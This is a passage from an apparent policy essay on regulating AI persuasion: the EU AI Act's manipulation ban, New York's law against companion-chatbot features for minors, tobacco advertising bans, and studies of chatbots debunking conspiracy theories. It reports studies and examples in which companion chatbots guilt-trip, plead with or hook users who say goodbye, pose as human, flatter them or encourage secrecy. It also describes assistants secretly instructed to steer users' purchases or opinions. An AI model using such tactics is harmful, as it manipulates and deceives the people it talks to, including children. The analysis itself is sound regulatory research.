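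But the woman has lost perhaps €15. The Commission counts the number of people affected as a factor, but it also requires the effect on each individual to be material and significant. The assistant therefore seems to be legal under Article 5, even if ten million customers each overpay by €15, for a total of €150 million. It might still be illegal under EU consumer law, which forbids misleading commercial practices and has no threshold of significant harm. If the assistant sold pensions instead of kettles, the same hidden instruction could break both laws.

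### Is the harm threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban's conditions set a high threshold and include "some highly subjective elements". For example, it says that profiling voters for political targeting could affect people significantly enough to trigger data protection rules on automated decisions without causing significant harm under the AI Act.

The ban does not exclude slow harm, such as the damage from years of contact with a manipulative AI companion. The Commission tells regulators to consider cumulative effects and notes that psychological harm can build up without being apparent at first. After several years, though, it would be difficult to prove that the companion caused the harm, because the person's life would have changed in other ways too.

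A more serious gap is that the ban would probably miss harm spread thinly across many people, such as covert influence over an election, which is among the main things people fear from AI persuasion. The secretly instructed assistant in the experiment by Velez and colleagues barely moved its users' opinions. A company that did the same to 50 million people before a referendum would deceive all of them and might affect a close result. But each person's opinion would change so little that a regulator would struggle to show material distortion, let alone significant harm to any one person.

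The ban partly covers accurate but misleading output. The Commission recommends drawing on consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that even correct information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. For example, a chatbot could count as deceptive if it quoted an investment's excellent returns since 2023 but left out the crash in 2022. A campaign chatbot that openly argues for its candidate with accurate facts would be lawful persuasion, even though Lin and colleagues found that facts are among the most effective tools such chatbots have.

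There are still good reasons for a high threshold for harm. Article 5 can force a company to take a whole product off the market, and techniques that exploit biases are common in useful products. The Commission describes a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, and a training program that sends employees fake scam emails to teach them to recognise real ones. Both manipulate people but are legal because they are unlikely to cause significant harm. Without the harm condition, regulators would have to exempt such systems one by one or define manipulation precisely enough to exclude them. Sunstein would limit a right not to be manipulated to egregious cases for much the same reason.

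Defenders of the threshold can also point out that other laws deal with lesser harms. This argument works well for the kettle but less well for politics, because consumer law covers purchases rather than votes, and rules on political advertising may not apply to a chatbot whose maker quietly gives it a political slant. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, but many chatbots and other AI products are not online platforms.

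Of the six systems used earlier to test draft rules, Article 5 does not ban the tutor, the navigation app or the spam filter in the forms described, so it is not over-inclusive for them. But it also leaves out the campaign chatbot, almost certainly leaves out the news feed, and covers the companion only if it does serious harm. Burtell and Woodside warned that a ban would either cover much of AI or leave many loopholes, and the European legislators clearly preferred to leave loopholes.

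A compromise would be to lower the harm threshold for covert political persuasion and reduce the fine to match. The Act already has lower fines for lesser offences, such as failing to mark AI-generated content. But with a lower threshold, cases would depend more on the definition of a manipulative technique, which is the part of the rule that regulators would find hardest to apply. The compromise might work best if it required proof of a hidden instruction, because investigators can find that in a company's records.

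### Fines and the changes of 2026

A company that breaks either manipulation rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

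The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, adding two practices to Article 5 and leaving the wording of both manipulation rules unchanged. The new bans cover AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces them to the negotiating positions that the Council and Parliament took in March 2026.

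The new bans do not require regulators to prove that anyone suffered significant harm or made a different decision. A company breaks them if it markets a system for producing the forbidden material, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. The bans are easier to apply than the manipulation rule because an inspector can usually recognise the forbidden material by looking at it, whereas a manipulative answer often looks like any other. Finding out whether an adult consented may take more work.

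The amendments do change who enforces the manipulation rules. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, now alone enforces them for most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would handle the political feed on a platform like X, while a national authority would handle the shopping assistant if a small retailer had built it on another company's model. National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate a system under its control, and within four months it must either tell them it will act or explain why it won't.

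Enforcement has been slow to start. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliament and Council acknowledged delays when they amended the Act. Twenty months after the manipulation ban took effect, the first prominent test of the Union's AI rules concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This suggests that regulators had not yet brought a major manipulation case or imposed a large fine, though a national authority could have handled a smaller case without much publicity.

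## What happens when a law lists forbidden chatbot behaviour?

Under the European rule, a regulator has to decide whether a technique was manipulative, whether it distorted someone's behaviour and whether significant harm was likely. New York's legislators avoided all three questions by listing forbidden behaviours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed their bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will ban companies from offering users under 18 a chatbot with any of twelve features. The state's attorney general won't have to show that a child came to harm, that anyone changed their mind or that the company intended to manipulate.

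The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) calls these "unsafe AI companion features". They fall into five rough groups, shown here with invented examples.

| Group | What the chatbot may not do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine | "I was lonely while you were at school." |
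| Claiming a relationship | Imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure; simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies | "As your therapist, I'd skip the party." |
| Emotional and social pressure | Present something as its own opinion or emotional appeal; flatter the user; bring up the user's emotions unprompted; put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | "I think you're too clever to listen to your parents." |
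| Personal memory | Use health details or other personal matters learned more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session | "Are you still upset about your grandfather?" |
| Dangerous content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | "Don't tell your mum about this." |

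Much of this resembles the mechanisms of persuasion that El-Sayed and colleagues listed for developers, such as building rapport, seeming human and personalising responses. New York law restricts versions of these mechanisms, but only for some users.

The memory rule bars the chatbot from using personal matters from any previous session, so the twelve-hour limit matters only within a single long session. If a girl closes the app and opens a new session ten minutes later, the chatbot may not use what she said about her parents' divorce. The law doesn't restrict storing this information, and it doesn't define a session.

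### Who gets the restricted version

A company may offer the twelve features only if it has checked the user's age by a permitted method and doesn't know that the user is a minor. It can't defend itself by saying it didn't know a user's age. Until regulations change this, the company may take a user's word only if the user claims to be under 18, so a box marked "I am an adult" won't be enough. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

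This law therefore restricts adults only until they prove their age. A 50-year-old who refuses the check will get the same chatbot as a child, but once he passes it, the law no longer stops the chatbot from flattering him or telling him that it misses him.

The attorney general can ask a court for up to $25,000 per violation, and for the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text has no rule for counting violations. If a chatbot made 1,000 children feel guilty once each, and a court counted each child as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million.

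### Why the sponsors wanted it

The sponsors talked mainly about children's safety, not children's opinions. At the signing, Hochul described a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Hochul said the chatbot had been encouraging him, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the lower house, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

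Emotional pressure was also a target. The sponsor's memo, summarised by Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users lose interest, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them talking. Many teenagers use such products. In a survey by the child safety group Common Sense Media, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month, according to Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*.

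The sponsors did not limit the law to products sold as companions. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet supporting an earlier version of the bill, argues against such a limit because even more young people use general-purpose chatbots. The group says children often start with schoolwork, move on to personal subjects, and then tend to take the answers as advice from a trusted friend. The Raine case also involves a general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT. These are good reasons to base the law on what a chatbot does instead of how a company advertises it.

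### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best evidence for a list like this concerns the moment when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. A goodbye signals to the software that a user is about to leave, and many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras.

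The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, and the rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation. None of its replies were manipulative, which shows that a companion can let people leave politely. The test doesn't show whether anyone at the other five companies planned these replies, but the attorney general wouldn't need to know that under New York's law.

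To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale up to 100. The table's last column is an interpretation of the text of New York's law, not a court ruling.

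| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Intention to quit the app | On New York's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 46 | No |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 | Doubtful |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words, and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 74 | Yes, as posing as a person |
| Demanding an answer before the user leaves | 55 seconds | 60 | Arguable, as an emotional appeal |
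| "You're leaving already?", just as they were getting to know each other | 43 seconds | 48 | Probably, as claiming a relationship |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 70 | Yes, as an emotional appeal |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary farewell did. The promise of one more thing made people curious, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who told the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

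The message that worked best, an appeal to curiosity, is the one New York's list is least likely to cover. It contains no claim to be human, flattery or plea, and it doesn't override a safety guardrail. It was also the only message that kept people for more than a minute and a half without making them significantly more inclined to quit, complain or hold the company liable. A company wanting to keep young users talking could replace guilt with curiosity, which would probably be legal and better for business. The attorney general could try to add such messages to the list by regulation, but would have to argue that they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

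The study supports only part of the list. De Freitas and colleagues did not test flattery, political opinions or the use of things users had confided earlier. All their participants were adults, although the law is meant to protect children, who might be easier or harder to keep in a conversation. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have much wanted to leave. In a third experiment, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. This suggests that the tactic doesn't depend on a close bond, but it gives little evidence of how well guilt would work after a year of daily use.

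### Where the list covers too much

The law applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This definition covers ChatGPT, a French-tutoring app and a coding assistant as well as a virtual girlfriend. The Business Council, a New York business lobby, objected in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft with the same definition would cover homework tools, reading aids and research assistants. It argued that children from poorer families would lose most, because some use such tools in place of a private tutor.

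Some of the complaints in the memo are out of date. The earlier draft banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" and let injured users sue, but the legislature dropped both provisions. The final law exempts tools used solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if they cannot answer questions on anything else. A tutoring chatbot built on a general model could easily lose this exemption by answering a question about football.

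A tutor that loses the exemption is still legal. It is allowed to explain evolution to a doubtful teenager and urge her to finish her homework, so the law forbids far less legitimate behaviour than a ban on changing beliefs would. But the tutor can't do some things that good teachers ordinarily do. The Business Council worried about a tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The sentence contains an opinion and might count as flattery. If a pupil explained yesterday that her dyslexia makes long texts hard, the tutor isn't allowed to use that information to choose a shorter text today.

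Brinsa relays a more alarming example from the Future of Privacy Forum. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the next day asks it about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be barred from using the earlier conversation to warn the child, though it could still say that the bar contains peanuts and ask about allergies.

A company can keep its young users by removing the twelve features, so the Business Council exaggerates when it says the bill would effectively ban minors from using essential tools. But the features are hard to remove completely. The law covers those that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in a conversation, and it is unclear whether one stray compliment would be enough for a penalty. A company that can't rule out stray compliments might decide it is safer to turn children away.

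### Where it covers too little

Ranked feeds fall outside the law because they don't hold conversations, although another New York law restricts feeds for minors. The law also exempts chatbots whose sole purpose is customer service or strictly providing information about a business's products, if they can't discuss other subjects. A trainer shop's chatbot might therefore be free to tell a 14-year-old that it would be so happy to see him in the expensive pair, although the attorney general could argue that this isn't strictly information. A well-designed sales chatbot wouldn't need to say this anyway. The chatbots in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues steered customers largely by attaching caveats to rival books, which isn't one of the twelve listed features.

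The law also allows the campaign chatbot, even when it talks to minors. New York forbids outputs "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, so a chatbot may not tell a 17-year-old, "I think Harris has the better housing plan," but it may list six accurate facts that favour Harris's plan and leave out those that don't. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, presenting facts was among the most effective ways to persuade, so removing the words "I think" might make little difference. It might even help the campaign, because a one-sided list can look more neutral than an admitted opinion.

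The list works better against the companion that Burtell and Woodside imagined, which turns its user against a candidate. Such a companion depends on affection, shared history and the appearance of having its own views, and New York forbids it to display any of these to a minor. But minors can't vote, and the companion may still display all three to an adult who has passed the age check.

### Where ordinary conversation ends

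Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that the categories are broadly worded and somewhat undefined. She said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a boy writes that he failed his driving test and the chatbot answers, "That must be disappointing," it names an emotion he didn't mention. The law allows a direct response to what he wrote but not content about his emotions that goes beyond it, and the chatbot's answer could count as either.

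An inspector can usually tell from a transcript whether a chatbot claimed to be a real girl, produced sexual material or told a child to keep a secret. The terms "flattery", "emotional appeals" and "personal opinions" are much harder to apply, and they describe the behaviour closest to persuasion. Listing behaviours has therefore made the rules on identity and dangerous content fairly precise, but the rules on influence are still nearly as vague as the word "manipulative" in the European rule.

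An earlier version of the law restricted flattery more narrowly. According to Common Sense Media's fact sheet, it covered chatbots that put validation or engagement ahead of the user's safety. Such a rule would let a chatbot praise a pupil's essay but not her plan to stop eating. The final law keeps a similar condition for engagement but forbids flattery outright. The attorney general therefore doesn't have to prove that the flattery was unsafe, but even a remark like "What a clever question!" could be illegal.

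California took a different approach in September 2026. Levy reports that its law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did to reduce them and submit to an independent audit. The law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour, but according to Brinsa it generally requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. A company can therefore defend itself by showing that it tested its chatbot properly, even if one bad reply got through. An auditor might also notice a new tactic, such as promising one more thing, that nobody had thought to list. But parents and officials can't tell from a transcript whether the company broke the law.

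Other states can copy either model. Legislators across the country introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### A forecast from 2021

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Barnes noted that the companion app Replika was already making users feel guilty to keep them talking. In the central scenario of several in the essay, by about 2031 people worry that the young spend more time with AI than with each other. They discuss banning companion bots from using certain techniques to increase engagement, such as guilt-tripping, but no enforceable ban follows.

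The same scenario includes a broader ban on AI characters that push conspiracy theories, seek money from their users or try to keep them chatting for longer. The ban is meant to stop people from using AI to start cults. The authorities shut down any that get too big, but small ones keep appearing. Barnes's optimistic scenario has a ban on romantic chatbots for under-18s within five years.

New York's law already goes further than the central scenario on guilt-tripping, at least on paper and for minors. It came almost exactly five years after the essay and in some ways exceeds the optimistic scenario, since it covers friendly chatbots as well as romantic ones. But Barnes's doubt was about enforcement, and the attorney general can't bring a case under the new law until January 2027. For adults who have proved their age, the central scenario still looks accurate, because the law's list lets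 companies make them feel guilty about logging off.

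## Do partial bans only move persuasion elsewhere?

New York's law stops companies from making teenagers feel guilty for logging off, but a company can still try to keep them online by making them curious. This is called displacement, where a forbidden activity moves into channels that a ban does not cover. If all the forbidden persuasion moves, a partial ban achieves nothing. Governments have restricted advertising for more than half a century, so there is some evidence on how much advertising moves when it is restricted.

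### Cigarettes

Britain banned tobacco advertising on television in 1965, the United States banned it on television and radio in 1971, and Finland banned it in all media in 1977. The economists Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) concluded in *Tobacco Advertising* that a comprehensive set of bans can reduce smoking, but a limited set will have little or no effect.

They used data from 22 rich countries between 1970 and 1992 and classified each country's rules as weak (including no ban), limited or comprehensive. Their model controlled for prices, incomes, unemployment, lasting differences between countries and trends common to all. In the version published in 2000, they estimated that if all the countries adopted comprehensive bans, tobacco consumption would fall by 5.4% and cigarette consumption by 7.4%. Limited bans never had a statistically significant effect.

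A limited ban might do so little for two reasons. Companies can move their spending to media the ban doesn't cover. Each extra advert also has less effect than the one before, so if people already see cigarette adverts everywhere, removing some of them changes little. But Saffer (2004) says in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* that a ban can make the same budget less effective even when the company spends all of it.

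These estimates are disputed. In *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy*, Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues (2007) reviewed 24 studies. Eighteen found that consumption fell after a ban, but the fall was significant in only ten. They point out that Saffer and Chaloupka found the larger effect of comprehensive bans only when they limited the analysis to 1984–1992. Saffer and Chaloupka said this was because too few countries had comprehensive bans before then. It is also possible that bans work slowly, by changing how people think about smoking.

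Nelson's *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans* examined 20 countries from 1970 to 1995 and found no effect on cigarette consumption from advertising bans of any severity. Nelson argues that the decline in smoking partly caused the bans by making them politically easier to pass, so consumption would have fallen in countries with strict bans anyway.

More recent evidence is more favourable to bans, including partial ones. *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence, initiation and cessation* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 16 studies. Bans were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking. In a country where 25% of people smoked, that would mean a fall to about 21%. Bans were also associated with a 37% lower risk of starting to smoke, but not with quitting. According to the journal's publisher, BMJ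 Group, most of the studies looked only at partial bans, which counts against the theory that partial bans do nothing. Most were also observational, so Nelson's objection may apply to them too.

Gauthier and colleagues found a similar difference between starting and quitting X's algorithm. Switching it on changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. A ban may therefore be better at protecting people who have not yet been persuaded than at undoing the persuasion of those who have.

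Comprehensive bans probably reduce smoking more than partial ones do. Whether partial bans have any effect is less certain, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming they have none.

### Where the adverts went

Tobacco companies looked for other channels. According to one study that Quentin and colleagues reviewed, total advertising spending in the United States fell at first after the 1971 ban, while spending on printed adverts rose sharply. When Canada banned tobacco advertisements in the late 1980s, companies spent more on sponsorship and put cigarette brands on other goods, such as Camel boots. In Britain, after a 2002 law closed most other channels, shop displays became one of the few remaining ways to reach customers, according to *Retail Price and Point of Sale Display of Tobacco in the UK* (Spanopoulos, Ratschen and colleagues, 2012).

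Wakefield, Terry and colleagues (2000) observed a change like this as it happened, in *Changes at the Point-of-Sale for Tobacco Following the 1999 Tobacco Billboard Ban*. A legal settlement required the removal of tobacco adverts from American billboards by 24 April 1999. Observers visited 1,484 shops in the two months before that date and 1,980 others in the two months after.

| What observers found | Shops before the ban | Shops after the ban |
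|---|---|---|
| Any tobacco promotion | 43% | 52% |
| Money-off offers | 32% | 41% |
| Free gifts with a purchase | 4% | 9% |
| Tobacco adverts outside the shop | 55% | 60% |
| Branded objects, such as clocks and shopping baskets | 66% | 73% |

All these increases were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between the shops. But the ban covered the whole country, so there were no shops without it for comparison. Companies had also been spending more in shops before the ban, from $856 million in 1987 to $2.74 billion in 1997. Some of the increase in 1999 might have happened without the ban.

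Spending that moves elsewhere can also reach fewer people. *The Effectiveness of Tobacco Marketing Regulations on Reducing Smokers’ Exposure to Advertising and Promotion*, a survey of smokers in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States between 2002 and 2008, found that they noticed significantly less tobacco marketing immediately after new restrictions, even though shop adverts and special prices were still widely legal. The marketing that moved to other channels therefore probably replaced only part of the exposure lost to the restrictions.

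As another side effect, the American ban of 1971 ended the requirement that broadcasters air one anti-smoking message for every five or so cigarette adverts. A ban on persuasion can therefore remove some of the opposing persuasion as well. An election rule that banned one party's chatbots would also remove the other party's replies to them.

### How much has to move

Suppose a campaign persuades 100 people, 20 through each of five channels, and a law bans two of the channels, which accounted for 40 of those people. The table shows how many people the campaign would still persuade, depending on how much of the banned effort moves to the other three channels and how well it works there.

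| Banned effort that moves | If it works as well as before | If it works half as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Half | 80 | 70 |
| All | 100 | 80 |

In general, the number of people the ban saves from persuasion is:

reduction = persuasion through the banned channels × (1 − share that moves × relative effectiveness after moving)

If half the effort moves elsewhere and works half as well there, the reduction is 40 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 30 people. The ban achieves nothing only if all the effort moves and works just as well as before. It could backfire if the effort works better elsewhere, but a competent campaign would usually have moved it there already.

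Three open channels that reach few people may therefore matter less than one that works as well as the banned ones.

### Children's television and political adverts

Quebec has banned commercial advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980. In *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children*, Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis (2011) studied the ban's effect on fast-food spending, using household surveys from 1984 to 1992. They compared households with and without children, French speakers with English speakers, and Quebec with neighbouring Ontario. Language mattered because English-speaking children in Quebec could watch channels from outside the province, which still carried the adverts, while French-speaking children mostly watched channels made in Quebec.

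Dhar and Baylis estimated that the ban made affected households 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week and reduced spending on it by US$88 million a year. They concluded that such bans can work if media markets do not overlap. Restaurants could still advertise to parents, but this evidently did not fully replace advertising to children. Children with phones can now watch videos from anywhere, so the same ban would probably do less today.

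The European Union's rules on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, had a different outcome. They required labels showing who had paid for political adverts and restricted the use of personal data for targeting, but did not ban the adverts. Google and Meta decided that the rules were too burdensome and uncertain, and stopped carrying political adverts in the Union. Meta also stopped carrying adverts about social issues, so a charity campaigning on homelessness could no longer advertise its cause there. The rules had a fairly narrow aim but became over-inclusive because the companies found it easier to leave the market than to comply.

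Politicians could still post on the platforms for free, ask supporters to share their posts, and buy adverts on television, on posters or from other websites. Free posts are an imperfect substitute for adverts. A new party with money but few followers can't pay to appear in people's feeds, while a well-known politician keeps an existing audience. The reach of free posts also depends more on the platform's ranking algorithm, so politicians have a reason to write whatever it ranks highly. Free posts are also harder for outsiders to trace because, unlike adverts, they may have no buyer or price.

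Even if none of the advertising moved elsewhere, the total effect of the companies' withdrawal on voters might be small, since Allcott and colleagues detected no effect when they removed political adverts from Americans' feeds. The withdrawal may have changed who gets attention more than how much persuasion takes place.

### Subliminal messages

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted that he had too little data for the result to mean anything, but the claim alarmed people, and British broadcasting rules still forbid such images in adverts. The rule is easy to state, and an inspector can check an advert frame by frame.

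Subliminal advertising may have some effect. *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, a Dutch experiment from 2006, found that flashing the name of an iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty. Advertisers lose little by obeying the ban on subliminal advertising, so they have little reason to look for a replacement. The ban's apparent success is therefore weak evidence that banning a profitable technique would work equally well.

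### How firms might avoid a ban

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe in *Red Teaming AI Policy* how companies could follow the letter of the European Union's AI Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", because it falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Their taxonomy has three tiers:

- Scope: the company arranges its product so that the law doesn't apply to it. When the Union began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that didn't legally count as genetically modified.
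- Exemptions: the company claims an exception. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research.
- Categories: the company accepts that the law applies but gets itself or its product into a class with lighter duties.

Yew and colleagues present their strategies as hypotheses. The Act was too new for much evidence of how companies were responding, and courts may reject some of the arguments. Three of the strategies could be used to get around the earlier setting rule, which bars anyone from using AI to persuade voters on behalf of an election campaign.

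The campaign could add what Yew and colleagues call a human veneer. It could hire people to chat with voters online by reading and sending replies that a chatbot suggests, then say that a human did the persuading. Yew and colleagues note that people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the human might change the replies very little. Lawmakers could extend the rule to any message that AI helped draft, but then it would also cover a candidate who used AI to tidy up a speech.

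Having workers supervise the conversations would be expensive, though. If 100,000 voters each had a 20-minute conversation, and each worker handled one voter at a time, the campaign would need more than 33,000 hours of work. Supervising five conversations at once would cut that to about 6,700 hours, but workers would exercise less judgement in each one.

Another strategy is "reverse AI-washing", in which a company disguises AI as ordinary software. The campaign could have a model write 50,000 replies to voters' likely questions before the ban takes effect, then use a simple keyword search to pick one. No AI would be running when a voter asked about hospital waiting times. But the search couldn't follow up on something unexpected, such as the voter's own bad experience in a hospital, so the conversation would lose much of what distinguishes a chatbot from a leaflet.

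The third strategy is to define a product's purpose narrowly. Under the AI Act, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market usually has the most duties, but a customer who changes the system's intended purpose can take over some of them. Yew and colleagues suggest that this gives developers a reason to avoid anticipating how customers might use their products. A developer could sell a "general conversation assistant", forbid political use in its terms of use and leave a campaign's contractor to write the persuasive instructions. If the contractor was a small firm that closed after the election, there might be nobody left to fine. Lawmakers can prevent this by making both companies responsible, as the Act does for manipulation.

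Yew and colleagues note that the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices, so it offers no way around the bans. But companies may not need workarounds where the law already has gaps, such as the Act's requirement of significant harm.

Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state plainly that adding a superficial human or software layer doesn't exempt a system. That would help, but it would leave open how much a person must contribute before a message is their own.

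### Is AI persuasion easier to move than advertising?

In some ways, AI persuasion is easier to move than tobacco advertising. A tobacco company that lost its billboards had to negotiate with thousands of shops, whereas a campaign that loses its chatbot can have the same model write emails, telephone scripts or posts for volunteers within minutes. The move may also be invisible, because Wakefield and colleagues could send observers into shops, but observers can't see private conversations. Campaigns could also get around a ban by using published open-weight models, which people can run on their own hardware.

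However, the channels that campaigns switch to may be less persuasive. Lin and colleagues' chatbots shifted some American voters about four times as far as traditional political adverts had. If a campaign in the invented example had to move all its spending from banned channels to one a quarter as effective, it would persuade 70 people instead of 100 with the same budget. The comparison between chatbots and adverts is rough, because it comes from different studies and willing participants, but it suggests that a ban on persuasive conversation could reduce total persuasion even if every campaign immediately switched to another channel.

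Human substitutes would also lose some of AI's advantage. A worker who types out a chatbot's suggestions would face much the same limits on speed and length that erased the AI's lead over coached debaters in the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, though a worker who only presses "send" would avoid them. Lawmakers who want to let human campaigners use AI might therefore care less about whether a person is involved than about how many conversations that person handles.

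Persuasion also needs an audience, and a few companies control much of the access to large audiences online, as the end of political adverts on Google and Meta showed. A ban that these companies enforce could quickly close a large channel. It would do less to stop persuasion by the companies themselves, because a company that wants to favour a candidate already has an audience and can switch from its chatbot to its feed without anyone's permission.

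A partial ban is therefore most likely to reduce total persuasion when the banned channel works much better than the alternatives, or when the alternatives can't reach the same people. A ban on campaign chatbots might meet the first condition. So might a ban on sponsored recommendations by shopping chatbots, since Salvi and colleagues found that merely placing sponsored books at the top had little effect. A ban on one manipulative phrase in a companion app probably meets neither condition, because the app can immediately try another phrase on the same user.

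Closing several channels at once helps for the same reason. *Tobacco in Australia*, a reference work on tobacco control, observes that each further medium a government closes leaves companies with fewer substitutes. A government can keep banning media for cigarette advertising until little remains except the packet. But a list of banned channels for AI persuasion would soon include emails, search results and writing assistants, and the ban would again cover much of ordinary AI.

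Researchers could measure what tobacco bans did from recorded cigarette sales, but nobody keeps a similar count of changed minds. To find out whether a ban on AI persuasion had reduced persuasion or only moved it, a government would have to start measuring before the ban began, for example by regularly asking voters where they had encountered political arguments and whether their views had changed.

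## What would a broad ban cost?

A ban broad enough to stop every harmful use of AI persuasion would also stop the helpful ones. Many of these go unnoticed because people rarely think of a search engine or a maths tutor as persuasive. Others involve open argument, as when a chatbot talks people out of conspiracy theories.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the theory, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model over about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model argued against the theory and responded to each person's evidence, while the control group discussed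 an unrelated topic with it.

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. In the first, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Two months later, the effect had not significantly faded. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview lowered their belief by about six points.

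The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this research as having 2,190 participants, but its data contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, explained that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected dataset from Costello, Pennycook and Rand, released that September, has 2,044 people in the main analyses. The average reduction is still about 20% and lasts two months. Brendan Nyhan, who led the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

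In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then ran several versions of the conversation with 1,290 believers to find out which part persuaded people.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
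| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

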